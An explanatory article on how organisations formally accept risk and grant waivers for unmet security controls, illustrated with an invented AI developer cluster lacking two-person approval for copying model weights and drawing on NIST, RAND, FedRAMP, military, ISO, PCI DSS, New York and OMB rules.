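# Formal risk acceptance and waivers for unmet security controls at AI developers

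## What does it mean to accept the risk of a missing security control?

Formal risk acceptance is a practice in information security in which a person with authority records a decision to go ahead with an activity despite a stated risk, usually one created by a missing safeguard. Standards and company policies require *security controls*, which are technical, physical or organisational safeguards such as a guarded server room or a second approval before an administrator deletes a database. An organisation has a *control gap* when a required control is absent, incomplete or not working. It can then close the gap, stop the activity that the gap endangers, or continue under a decision signed by a named person. US federal agencies follow a version of this process before they put a computer system into operation, and many companies have their own. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build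 the most capable models, face the same choice over a trained model, because a thief can copy the whole model and nobody can then take it back.

### A cluster that cannot enforce the rule

Suppose a developer's policy requires two people to approve any copying of *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. On most of the developer's machines, software blocks an engineer's request for a copy until a colleague approves it. The developer then installs a new computing cluster (a large group of linked machines that work as one) whose storage system can't require the second approval, so six administrators can each copy the weights alone. The engineers think they need four months to fix this, and the research team wants to start a training run on the cluster next week.

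The rule in this made-up cluster is a real one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards that federal agencies follow, calls it dual authorization or two-person control and recommends it to guard against insiders who abuse their access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, adopts NIST's text and adds that the rule matters more at private companies because they have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a working version in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission later expires automatically.

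### Four responses to a risk

Security guidance usually lists four ways to respond to a risk. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Risk Response*, a standard for that US state's agencies, gives them as avoidance, reduction, sharing and acceptance. Most of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *risk response* list five because they separate sharing a risk from transferring it, but the distinction makes little practical difference.

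In the invented case, the developer avoids the risk if it keeps the weights off the new cluster until the fix is ready. It reduces the risk (NIST's word is "mitigate") if it builds the missing approval step or cuts the number of administrators from six to two. It shares the risk if someone else agrees to bear part of the loss. FedVTE, a US government training service, gives insurers and outside security firms as examples. Sharing does little for stolen weights, since an insurance payout does not get the file back. The developer accepts the risk if it loads the weights and starts the run.

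Accepting a risk does not by itself change any system. According to FedVTE's course text, the organisation continues operating and the risk typically does not go down. The text also allows for acceptance after another step has lowered the risk, and sensible decisions more often take this form. The signer then accepts the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after counting the controls actually in place.

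An organisation can also combine responses over time. NIST's guide *Managing Information Security Risk* gives the example of an organisation that opens an unfiltered connection to an outside communications provider in an emergency. It accepts the risk for a limited time, then avoids it by cutting the connection, then searches its systems for malware or signs of intrusion from the open period, and in the long run installs controls that handle such connections more securely. The developer with the faulty cluster would probably want to do something similar, accepting the risk now and fixing the cluster within four months. NIST's catalogue of controls treats the fix as a separate duty. According to the text reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *RA-07 Risk Response*, an organisation that chooses to mitigate a risk but cannot finish at once must write an entry in a "plan of action and milestones",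 a dated list of promised repairs, so an accepted risk with no such entry is one the organisation intends to keep.

NIST considers acceptance appropriate when the risk falls within the organisation's *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk that its leaders have decided to live with. Its example is a data centre in the north-eastern United States whose owners do nothing about earthquakes because large ones are rare there. But NIST also allows organisations to accept substantially greater risk for compelling mission, business or operational needs, and gives the example of an agency that shares very sensitive information with first responders to stop a terrorist attack. This exception considerably weakens the limit set by risk tolerance, since a training run that starts next week is also a business need. The passage sets no threshold for how compelling the need must be, so much depends on who makes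 the judgement.

### Acceptance, waiver, substitute, breach, new rule

People in the field use several of these words loosely, and the differences are easier to see on the cluster than in the abstract.

A *risk acceptance* is a decision to proceed despite a known danger. Its central statement might read: "Until the end of February, one dishonest administrator, or an attacker who has taken over one administrator's account, could copy the weights without anyone's help. I know this and choose to proceed."

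A *waiver*, which many companies call an exception, is written permission to operate with a named control unmet, usually for a limited time. For example, a waiver might allow a cluster to hold model weights without two-person approval until the end of February. A single form often both accepts a risk and waives a control, but either can happen alone. The data centre owners who disregard earthquakes have accepted a risk without breaking any rule. A manager can also sign a waiver that names the control and the end date but leaves out what could go wrong. This is worse than accepting a risk without a waiver, because the manager may never have considered that the weights could be stolen.

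A *compensating control* is a substitute safeguard meant to reduce the same risk as the missing control. The developer could alert its security team whenever anyone reads a large part of the weights, or cap the speed at which data can leave the cluster. Anthropic has put early caps of this kind in place, reasoning that a model's weights are so large that a low enough limit would make it very difficult to get them out before someone notices. NIST (2021), in a set of questions and answers for federal agencies, advises organisations to look for compensating controls wherever they do not or cannot mitigate a risk, and to record and monitor the risk as well. The developer still needs a waiver when it uses a substitute, because the policy still requires two people. The substitute may also be less effective, since a second approver can stop a copy before it starts, while an alert may reach the security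 team when the copy is already under way.

In non-compliance, the weights are on the cluster, the approval step is missing, and nobody with authority has decided whether to accept the risk. The machines are in the same state as under a waiver with no compensating controls, and the weights are just as easy to steal.

Finally, the developer can change the rule. If it rewrites the policy so that two people must approve copying "where technically feasible", the cluster immediately complies. The risk is the same, but the developer no longer has an exception to list or an end date to meet. Sometimes the change is justified because the old rule was a bad one. An *escape clause*, a provision in a developer's published safety framework that lets it relax or suspend a commitment under stated conditions, also changes the commitment without changing the system.

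A standard's scope can have a similar effect. Anthropic's document concerns AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection that the company defines for itself. The ASL-3 security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The six administrators would meet that definition. Anthropic uses two-person control anyway, but a developer that did only what such a standard requires could leave the risk from those six people unaddressed without a waiver, because no requirement would be unmet.

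### What the signature does

If acceptance leaves the machines as they were, it is fair to ask what the paperwork is for.

Accepting a risk means, in part, knowing about it. NIST's glossary includes a definition of risk response as an "intentional and informed decision", and a dated signature is evidence that the decision was both. If someone steals the weights in January, a waiver from November proves that the developer knew about the gap and shows roughly what it knew. Without a waiver, investigators have to work out from old messages whether anybody had noticed. Signing also makes it harder for the signer to plead ignorance later, and that discomfort is probably a large part of why the practice works when it works.

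The signature also establishes who is accountable for the outcome. A risk-mitigation procedure from the Missouri Office of Administration requires agencies to name the individual, not just the department or committee, who decided to accept, avoid, limit or transfer each risk. Security teams use the term *risk owner* for the person accountable for a risk and for the decision to treat or accept it. They record the owner's name in a *risk register*, the central list of known risks with the owner, treatment and status of each. In the federal government, a senior *authorizing official* has the authority to accept a system's risk, and NIST does not let the system's manager hold that role because the two interests conflict. The head of the research team in the invented case has the same conflict because she wants the cluster next week.

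A rule that someone must sign also removes the easiest option, which is to carry on without deciding. If no one with the authority will sign, the developer has to repair the cluster or keep the weights off it. Because the acceptance has an end date, the engineers must either finish the fix by February or ask again, which is harder the second time.

Formal risk acceptance does not directly lower the chance of a theft. It helps only if the prospect of signing makes people fix missing controls, or refuse to accept the risk, more often than they otherwise would. Signing will not have this effect if it has no consequences for the signer.

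### Why stolen weights stay stolen

In NIST's example of an emergency connection, the organisation can recover afterwards by disconnecting and searching for malware. An AI developer can do little to recover once its model weights have been stolen.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why the weights deserve special care. They hold the result of the computing, data and improvements in method that made the model expensive to develop. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who holds the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). These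 figures are for models from a few years ago, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one is enormous.

A thief who has the weights can also use the model without the developer's supervision. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can watch for abuse, block requests and close accounts. Anthropic points out that stolen weights would let malicious actors run the model on other infrastructure, outside its monitoring and safeguards. The developer has no way to revoke stolen weights comparable to cancelling a stolen password, and the thief can easily make more copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

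A temporary waiver's end date limits how long the cluster is exposed but not how much harm could result, because weights copied out in the second week will still be outside the developer's control when the approval step goes live in the fourth month. "Only until February" is therefore less reassuring here than it would be for most other gaps.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND also proposed a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

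| Level | Attacker the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

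A system that meets a security level is only probably protected against the attackers that level covers. RAND writes that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, and says of SL5 only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. The task force behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues wants developers to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

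RAND lists a benchmark set of controls for each level, and each set builds on the ones below it. The SL3 list starts by requiring the organisation to have implemented all controls from SL1 and SL2. Approval by more than one person and the risk register both first appear at SL3. The invented gap is awkward at this level because protection against insiders is part of what separates SL3 from SL2, and the gap leaves the cluster open to them.

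Suppose the developer now announces that it meets SL3. Its policy includes the two-person rule, and software enforces the rule on every machine except those in one cluster, which has a waiver. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy of the weights lets a thief succeed even where security is otherwise comprehensive, and that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. By that reasoning, the developer's security level is only as high as the cluster's, and the announcement could be called true only in a loose sense.

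The claim to SL3 may still be honest if the compensating controls on the cluster would stop a rogue administrator. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it accepts that an organisation may reach the same goal in a slightly different way. But an outsider cannot judge whether the claim is honest, because the announcement gives the level and omits the waiver.

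In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had implemented its ASL-3 standard (its own scale, which is not RAND's SL3). The same document lists, among the work still ahead, "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better metrics to make sure that staff resolve exceptions on time. So a developer can declare a standard met while exceptions to its controls remain open, and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this. The document does not give the number of exceptions, the controls they affected or the names of any approvers. Readers can only guess whether any of them involved the model weights, and the word "bypasses" leaves open whether anyone had approved them all.

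## How does a US authorizing official accept risk for a government system?

A federal authorizing official accepts a system's risk by signing an *authorization to operate* (ATO), and an agency may not put a system into operation without one. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, 2018) sets out the procedure. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets agency policy, requires agencies to follow it. NIST lists the 2018 revision as final and names no successor. Companies may adopt the procedure voluntarily.

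Suppose a federal research agency, instead of a company, owns the cluster with the six administrators. It faces the same four-month repair and is in the same hurry to start.

### What the official reads

Before the official sees anything, a *control assessor* tests whether the required safeguards exist and work. On this cluster, the assessor would report that the storage system can't enforce two-person approval. The *system owner*, who is responsible for building and running the cluster, can then make quick repairs. The assessor tests again and updates the report, but leaves the original results unchanged. An owner who disagrees with a finding can attach a rebuttal, but the finding stays in the report.

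The system owner may still judge a finding inconsequential and leave it unfixed. The finding stays in the assessment report, so the authorizing official will learn of it only by reading that report.

SP 800-37 divides the authorize step into five tasks, R-1 to R-5. In R-1, the system owner assembles the *authorization package* and submits it. The package contains the security and privacy plans, which describe the controls in place or planned, the assessment reports, and the plan of action and milestones. That last document lists the resources for each planned repair and recommends whether to finish it before or after authorization. The package also includes an executive summary, although NIST calls it optional in its 2021 questions and answers. Because the owner compiles the package and wants the approval, an official who reads only the summary is probably getting the owner's view of the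 cluster.

NIST does not require an entry in the plan of action for a deficiency that the official accepts as residual risk, so the assessment report may be the only record of it. Counting the plan's open items can therefore understate how many controls are missing.

### From findings to a decision

In R-2, the official or a representative determines the total risk from the findings. The agency's senior information security officer and *risk executive* help with the analysis. The risk executive is a person or group with an agency-wide view who can supply facts that the package lacks, such as the agency's risk tolerance or which other systems depend on this one. For the cluster, the risk executive might know that the same administrators also manage two other sensitive systems.

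Task R-3 is the choice of how to respond to the risk. If the agency chooses to mitigate, the assessor retests the control once the repair is ready. If the official accepts the risk, the deficiency stays on file and the agency monitors four factors: threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact. An acceptance signed when six people could copy the model weights would need to be reviewed if that number grew to twenty, or if the next model trained on the cluster were far more capable.

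A representative may lead the work in R-2 and R-3, but only the official can make the decision in R-4. She must first consult the risk executive, then judge whether the risk is acceptable. NIST says that balancing security and privacy against mission and business needs is "paramount" to that judgement. The procedure specifies who decides and what that person should read beforehand, but like NIST's guidance on risk tolerance, it sets no limit on how much risk the official can accept. In 2025, for example, a Social Security Administration official approved a contested copy of a sensitive database.

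SP 800-37 describes the risk that the official accepts as risk to "organizational operations and assets, individuals, other organizations, and the Nation". NIST's glossary still includes an older definition of the authorizing official that covers only risk to the agency's operations, assets and individuals, alongside later ones that add other organisations and the nation. The wider scope matters for model weights because most of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people who have no connection to the agency. Those people have no part in the five tasks. The official decides for them as a public officer, but it is harder to say whether a company executive could claim comparable authority.

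### What the signed decision contains

The decision document states whether the system may operate, the terms and conditions, the date the authorization ends (or how often the official will review it), and any events that should prompt an earlier review. The official can move the end date at any time if she becomes more concerned. The system owner must acknowledge the conditions and carry them out, and the official must keep checking that the owner does.

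NIST gives examples of conditions for a similar case, in which an agency needs to test a system in live use before all its controls are fully in place. The official can limit the authorization to the length of the test. She can also minimize the number of users, restrict the hours of use, increase logging and monitoring, or switch off every function the test doesn't need. NIST adds that many of the controls should already be in place by the time of the test.

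For the cluster, such a decision might allow training until the end of February if only two administrators keep their access and the security team receives an alert about every large read of the weights. A suspected compromise of either administrator's account would trigger an immediate review. This is very close to a waiver with compensating controls. The main difference is that an ATO covers the whole system and all its gaps, while a waiver usually names one control.

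A decision this broad may not name the risks being accepted. NIST's list of what the decision must contain doesn't include them, so an official could sign a document that authorizes the cluster until February without mentioning administrators or theft. To learn what she accepted, an investigator would have to go back to the assessment reports and work out which deficiencies were still open on the day she signed. An agency can easily do better by writing the accepted risks into the decision, and it probably should for something as valuable as model weights.

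In R-5, the reporting task, the official tells other designated officials in the agency about the decision and any weaknesses that pose a significant risk, so that they can consider the system's risk alongside the agency's other risks. Each agency defines "significant" for itself. NIST calls for this report only where the head of the agency has delegated authorization to lower levels. The report goes only to people inside the agency, so it does not alert the outside organisations or members of the public whose risk the official has accepted.

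### Who may sign

An authorizing official is a senior official or executive who typically either oversees the system's budget or answers for the mission that the system supports. NIST's reason is that the signer should have enough authority to understand and accept the risk. An official who controls the budget can also pay for the missing control, and can't easily claim that someone else was responsible for funding it. Titles vary. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the two large public health insurance programmes, the authorizing official is the chief information officer. Only government personnel may hold the role, so a contractor that runs a federal system cannot accept its risk.

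The official can't delegate the acceptance. A designated representative may coordinate the assessment, approve the assessment plan, analyse the risk and negotiate repairs with the system owner, but may not make or sign the authorization decision. This prevents an official from passing an awkward decision to a deputy to sign and later claiming not to have known about it. It doesn't guarantee that a very senior person looks at every system, because the head of an agency can appoint authorizing officials at lower levels.

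NIST separates the system owner from the authorizing official, and it also wants the assessor to be independent enough for the findings to be credible. The authorizing official decides how much independence is enough, in consultation with the agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog), chief information officer and others. Agencies may assess their own controls. The authorizing official therefore sets the standard for the evidence she will rely on, which works better when she is worried about being misled than when she mostly wants the project to start.

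The separation has a more serious weakness. NIST allows a *mission owner*, the executive responsible for the work that a system supports, to serve as its authorizing official. The manager of the cluster could not sign for it, but the director of the research programme could, and the director wants the training run as much as the manager does, and probably more. There is still a decent argument for allowing this. Only someone who answers for the mission knows how much harm four months of delay would do, and an official with no stake in the work could refuse everything without consequences for herself.

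NIST warns in a footnote that authorizing officials may have "narrow or localized perspectives" and may not fully understand the risks they create for the whole organisation. The risk executive exists partly to correct this. But under SP 800-37, the official must only consult the risk executive and can decide without its agreement.

### Refusal and renewal

If the official finds the risk unacceptable and no immediate step can reduce it enough, she denies the authorization. A new system does not go into operation, and if the system is already running, the agency halts all activity on it. The official or her representative works with the owner to revise the plan of action, and the owner corrects the deficiencies and applies again.

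She can also rescind an authorization if the owner breaks its conditions or the system violates a policy. NIST gives the example of an owner who fails to maintain effective monitoring. If the cluster's administrators turned off the alerts that her decision required, she could rescind the authorization the same day.

An ordinary authorization to operate (ATO) expires, and the system's owner must then seek another. Under *ongoing authorization*, the official drops the end date and reviews the system at set intervals, using continuous monitoring data. An agency can move a system to this arrangement only if the system has had a full initial authorization and the agency has a working monitoring programme. The official then issues a new decision removing the old end date. Events that the agency defines in advance also trigger an immediate review.

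For most systems this is probably an improvement, because a package describes the system as it was around the time of the assessment and can go out of date within weeks. It works less well for a temporary gap. If the cluster loses its permission to run in February, the engineers who promised a fix by then have a firm deadline. With periodic reviews, the official has to notice that the fix is late and decide to act. NIST still holds her accountable for explicitly accepting the risk at each review, but lets the agency choose how formal her acknowledgement has to be.

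### Larger risks, more senior signatures

Under SP 800-37, the same official signs for the remaining risk, whether it is trivial or severe. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, instead requires a more senior person to accept a greater risk. It covers accidents, such as a vehicle fire or a weapon firing too early, rather than attacks. Edition E dates from 2012. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates its Change 1 to 27 September 2023, and Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* lists that version as current.

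The standard leaves the choice of officials to the Defense Department's instructions on buying equipment. The version of Instruction 5000.02 that the department issued in January 2015 set this ladder:

| Level of risk | Who accepts it | What that person runs |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Program manager | One acquisition programme |
| Serious | Program executive officer, or an official at that level | A group of related programmes |
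| High | Component acquisition executive | All acquisition for a military department or similar body |

The department has reorganised its acquisition instructions since 2015, and according to AcqNotes the standard now refers to whichever instruction in the 5000 series applies. So the table is better evidence of the principle than of current job titles.

Under the 2015 rules, the official had to sign the acceptance before any people, equipment or the environment were exposed to the hazard. Each acceptance covered only a given configuration and use of the system, so a programme might need several for the same hazard if the risk rose between tests. For serious and high risks, a representative of the service members who would operate the equipment also had to agree formally. SP 800-37 has no equivalent requirement, and it is a significant addition because the programme needs the agreement of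 someone who represents some of the people in danger.

Unlike a single signatory, a ladder of this kind deters casual acceptance. A program manager who is behind schedule can't accept a risk that might kill a crew, and has to explain it to someone who has less to lose from a delay. But the risk rating determines who signs, so if the manager's staff rate a serious risk as medium, the manager can still accept it. This would be a problem for the cluster, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that one of six administrators is dishonest or loses control of an account. An agency that copied the ladder for model weights would do better to base the signatory's level mainly on how much harm a theft could cause, which is somewhat easier to judge and harder to argue down.

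### Cloud services: the provider gives evidence and the agency accepts the risk

Much federal data now sits on commercial cloud services. NIST warns that an agency may have very limited control over an outside provider and may have to rely on trust. If the agency doesn't trust the provider enough, it can add compensating controls, accept more risk, find a better provider or do without the service.

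The General Services Administration's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse earlier work on a service instead of each examining it from scratch. The provider documents its controls and supplies the evidence, an independent assessor checks them, and FedRAMP reviews the result against its own rules.

When an agency relies on another organisation's package, its own authorizing official must still decide whether to accept the risk. SP 800-37 calls this decision an *authorization to use*. The official reads the package and considers its age, whether the agency will use the service in the same way, and how much risk the agency tolerates. She can ask the provider for more controls or information, and if the provider refuses, the agency can add its own controls. She must then sign a statement explicitly accepting the risk to her agency's information. NIST's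 list for the ATO does not include such a statement. She carries the same responsibility as an official who signs a full ATO, but the authorization to use needs no end date.

The security consultancy Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* reports that many commenters on FedRAMP's proposals misunderstood this division. They took its assessment baselines for a kind of risk acceptance, assuming that if FedRAMP had assessed a service at a given level, the risk of using it at that level was settled. FedRAMP replied that a baseline indicates how deep and complex the provider's information is. FedRAMP's old vocabulary probably added to the confusion, since it called its own approval an "authorization". On 4 May 2026 FedRAMP changed the word to "certification" throughout its marketplace. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that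 the change was meant to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate.

The change of name fits an earlier change in attitude. According to FedRAMP (2025), its board let final reviews focus on whether agencies had the information they needed to make their own decisions, rather than on trying to eliminate all risk. FedRAMP presents this as a way to clear a backlog. The change also leaves more of the risk judgment to the agency official, who now has less reason to assume that FedRAMP has screened out dangerous services.

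### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms change

FedRAMP's new route for cloud providers, called 20x, replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. It is organised around *Key Security Indicators*, statements of security outcomes that a provider can demonstrate from live data. The first pilot tested this approach at the lowest level of sensitivity. It ran from April to September 2025 and drew 26 complete submissions, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The second ran from November 2025 to the end of March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). It moved up to the moderate level, gave AI services priority for entry and received 14 qualifying submissions. The pilots show that automated evidence can work for a small group of willing providers, but they are too recent to show whether it leads officials to better decisions.

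The Consolidated Rules for 2026 turned the pilots into a regular programme and took effect on 4 July 2026 for new 20x certifications. Existing certifications, and new ones under the older "Rev5" route, come fully under the rules on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. Four classes replace the three former impact levels. Classes B, C and D correspond to low, moderate and high, while class A is a transitional step for providers who plan to earn a higher class.

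The most useful change for the authorizing official may be a quarterly report from each provider. The report must cover incidents and planned changes and list accepted vulnerabilities, presumably the weaknesses that the provider has decided to leave in place. The provider accepts risk for its own service and the agency accepts risk for its data, so the rules require the provider to tell the agency's officials which vulnerabilities it has accepted. An official who finds an alarming entry can ask for a fix, add her own safeguards or stop using the service.

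The rules also give the authorizing official a different role when a service changes. Older FedRAMP guidance, which ATO Pathways' *CA-6* reproduces, had an authorizing official or a joint board approve the types of significant change. FedRAMP now describes the process as a shift from requests to notifications. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the provider sorts its own significant changes into three categories. Routine recurring changes need no notice. For an adaptive change, which brings no substantive new risk, the provider notifies agencies within 10 business days after finishing. For a transformative change, which is likely to affect existing judgements about risk, the provider must give notice 30 business days before starting, again 10 days before, and twice more afterwards.

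Thirty business days is enough time for an official to reconsider her authorization if she reads the notice and has somewhere else to put the data. The weakness is that the provider categorizes its own changes. If it honestly believes a change is adaptive, it will report the change only after making it, too late for the official to object beforehand. The provider must include its reasons and a copy of its impact analysis, so she can challenge the category afterwards. She receives no notice of changes the provider treats as routine, so she cannot challenge how it categorized them.

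Providers used to have one hour to report any security incident. They now have 15 minutes for the more serious incidents in class D systems and up to one business day for the mildest ones in classes A and B. They also no longer have to report incidents in which a loss of confidentiality or integrity is possible but has not happened and is not likely. Officials will therefore hear about serious incidents sooner, but will not hear about some ambiguous ones that might have made them doubt a service.

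The Defense Department announced its own reform, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, in September 2025. It arranges security work in five phases, from design to operations, and the department wants automation and continuous monitoring to replace static checklists and occasional assessments. If it works as intended, more military systems will run under something like ongoing authorization. Their officials will have more current information about missing controls, but fewer authorizations will expire, so there will be fewer deadlines for fixing those controls.

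## What does a waiver record contain, who signs it, and when is it reviewed?

Unlike an authorization to operate, a waiver usually concerns a single missing control, so its author can state exactly what is missing, what might happen as a result and who chose to proceed without it. Four sets of written rules show how organisations keep such records.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, most recently revised in 2022. Organisations adopt it voluntarily and can hire an auditor to certify them. PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, binds businesses that handle card data. 23 NYCRR 500 is the cybersecurity rule that New York's Department of Financial Services enforces on the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. M-25-21 is an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on federal agencies' own use of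 AI.

None of these rules was written for model weights. PCI DSS applies to a developer that takes card payments, but only to the card data. M-25-21 mostly concerns safeguards such as testing an AI system before use or letting people appeal its decisions, and leaves computer security to other policies. A developer writing its own waiver policy would still have to answer the same four questions.

| Regime | Who approves | What goes in writing | When someone must look again | Who sees it |
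|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The risk owner | A treatment plan and acceptance of the residual risk | At intervals the organisation chooses, and after major changes | The organisation and its auditor |
| PCI DSS | The business proposes a substitute and the assessor judges it | A worksheet with six fields | Every yearly assessment | The assessor and whoever receives the compliance report |
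| 23 NYCRR 500 | The chief information security officer | Approval of a substitute control | At least once a year | The firm, and the regulator if it examines the records |
| M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | A determination that rests on a risk assessment of the specific system | Every year, and after significant changes | OMB within 30 days, and the public in summary |

### Who signs

ISO 27001 requires the risk owner to approve the plan for treating a risk and to accept the residual risk. The organisation chooses the risk owner, so a developer could satisfy the standard by appointing the head of the research team, even if that person has a reason to accept the risk, such as wanting to use a computing cluster the following week.

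New York State's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.15* (2017) lets a firm that finds it infeasible to encrypt stored confidential data use other effective controls if its chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of security, has reviewed and approved them in writing. The CISO can also approve a substitute for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A JD Supra note described this arrangement in 2023, when it was still a proposal, and the final rule kept it. For the largest firms, WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023) lists similar approvals for endpoint security and for blocking common passwords. A CISO usually has less to gain from an early start than a research head does, but she works for people who may gain a lot from it.

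OMB memorandum M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of AI uses, and encourages agencies to pick people who are accountable for the result. But only the chief AI officer can waive one of the minimum practices, and the officer can't delegate that decision. This waiver rule is easier to administer than the military's ladder, which depends on someone rating the risk honestly, because it is usually clear whether a required practice is missing. Unfortunately, the memorandum also makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI adoption, so the officer may feel that refusing a waiver counts against them.

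PCI DSS relies less on an internal signature. The business describes its substitute control in a worksheet, and an assessor decides whether the control is good enough. If it is, the requirement counts as met. Many smaller businesses assess themselves, so they have no such outside check.

### What the approver may approve

The regimes also differ in what a signer can approve. New York's rule and PCI DSS let a firm replace one control with another, but neither lets an executive accept a missing control without a substitute. New York's substitutes for multi-factor authentication must be "reasonably equivalent or more secure". PCI DSS requires a substitute to give a similar level of defence to the original and to go beyond what the standard already requires. If the developer's policy already required an alert whenever someone reads a large part of the weights, the developer could not, under the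 PCI DSS test, count that alert as compensation for the missing two-person approval.

The PCI DSS worksheet is the most specific about content. The business records the constraint that stops it from meeting the requirement, the purpose of the original control, the added risk from its absence, the substitute control, how someone tested the substitute, and how the business will keep it working. A hurried author would leave the last two fields out of a waiver. But a substitute that worked on the day of approval may stop working a month later because somebody changed a setting.

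ISO 27001 is looser. An organisation compares its controls with the standard's reference list of 93 and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives a reason for every control it leaves out. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. This suits a standard meant for all organisations, but it makes a certificate little guide to how much risk the holder has accepted.

M-25-21 lets an agency leave a required practice unmet, but only for limited reasons. OMB requires the chief AI officer to determine in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights or be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The officer must base this on a risk assessment of the specific system and its context, so she can't waive a practice for the whole agency. Expense or inconvenience alone is not one of the permitted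 reasons. The "unacceptable impediment" ground can still be interpreted broadly, because the person who wants the waiver also describes the work as critical, and a research head at an AI developer could describe almost any training run that way.

Officials who accept ordinary AI risks under the memorandum receive an independent review, which a waiver's signer may not. Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must write an impact assessment and have someone who did not work on the system review it. The person who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment. A developer could easily require the same for a waiver, so that the CISO reads an independent engineer's objections before signing.

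### Review is weaker than expiry

None of the four regimes makes a waiver expire automatically on a fixed date. ISO 27001 requires new risk assessments at intervals the organisation chooses. PCI DSS requires the assessor to re-examine every substitute control at each yearly assessment. Under M-25-21, the chief AI officer must certify each year that a waiver remains valid and must reassess it if the conditions or context of use change significantly. The officer may also revoke it at any time. The memorandum doesn't state what happens to a waiver if the officer misses the yearly certification.

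Under New York's rule, the CISO must review a substitute for encryption at least annually, while a firm that does not block common passwords needs fresh written approval each year, as WilmerHale explains. If a review is missed, the old approval probably still stands, but if a yearly approval is missed, the firm no longer has permission. Fresh approval is therefore closer to an expiry date, and is the better model for a gap that somebody has promised to fix.

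A year is also a long time for model weights because a cluster might hold several models in that period, each more attractive to a thief than the last, and an attacker needs to copy the weights only once.

### Who reads the record

An ISO certificate doesn't list the risks the organisation has accepted, so outsiders generally learn nothing about them. PCI DSS worksheets go into a compliance report that a business may have to show to its bank or the card companies, who would bear some of the cost of a theft.

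New York firms file a statement with the regulator by 15 April each year. Under section 500.17(b) of the rule, a firm either certifies that it materially complied during the previous year or acknowledges that it did not. The CISO and the highest-ranking executive must both sign. An acknowledgement must identify the sections the firm failed to meet, describe the extent of the failure, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are finished. The firm keeps the supporting records for five years.

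This filing gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask about gaps before April. It probably doesn't reveal approved substitutes, because the rule permits them and a firm with many written approvals could apparently certify compliance without listing any. The board may learn more from the CISO. Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023) notes that the CISO already had to report to the board each year on material cybersecurity risks, and that the 2023 amendments expanded the required contents of that report.

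M-25-21 requires the most disclosure. An agency's chief AI officer must track waivers centrally and report each grant or revocation to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The agency must also publish a summary of every waiver and its justification, or state publicly that it has none. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set 3 April 2026 as the deadline for those summaries. An agency that keeps some AI uses secret must still publish how many of them have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses but must publish its waivers. Intelligence agencies don't have to publish either.

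The rule on secret uses would suit AI developers well. A company may have good reason not to disclose which cluster lacks which control, since an attacker could use that information. It could still disclose the number of open waivers, which would be quite informative to customers and regulators but of very little use to an attacker.

### One known waiver

M-25-21 appears to still be in force. The text in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) confirms that it replaced an earlier memorandum, M-24-10, and agencies were applying it in the second half of 2026. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that, in a memo of 27 August, the government's personnel office told agencies to follow the minimum practices for high-impact hiring tools or ask their chief AI officer for a waiver.

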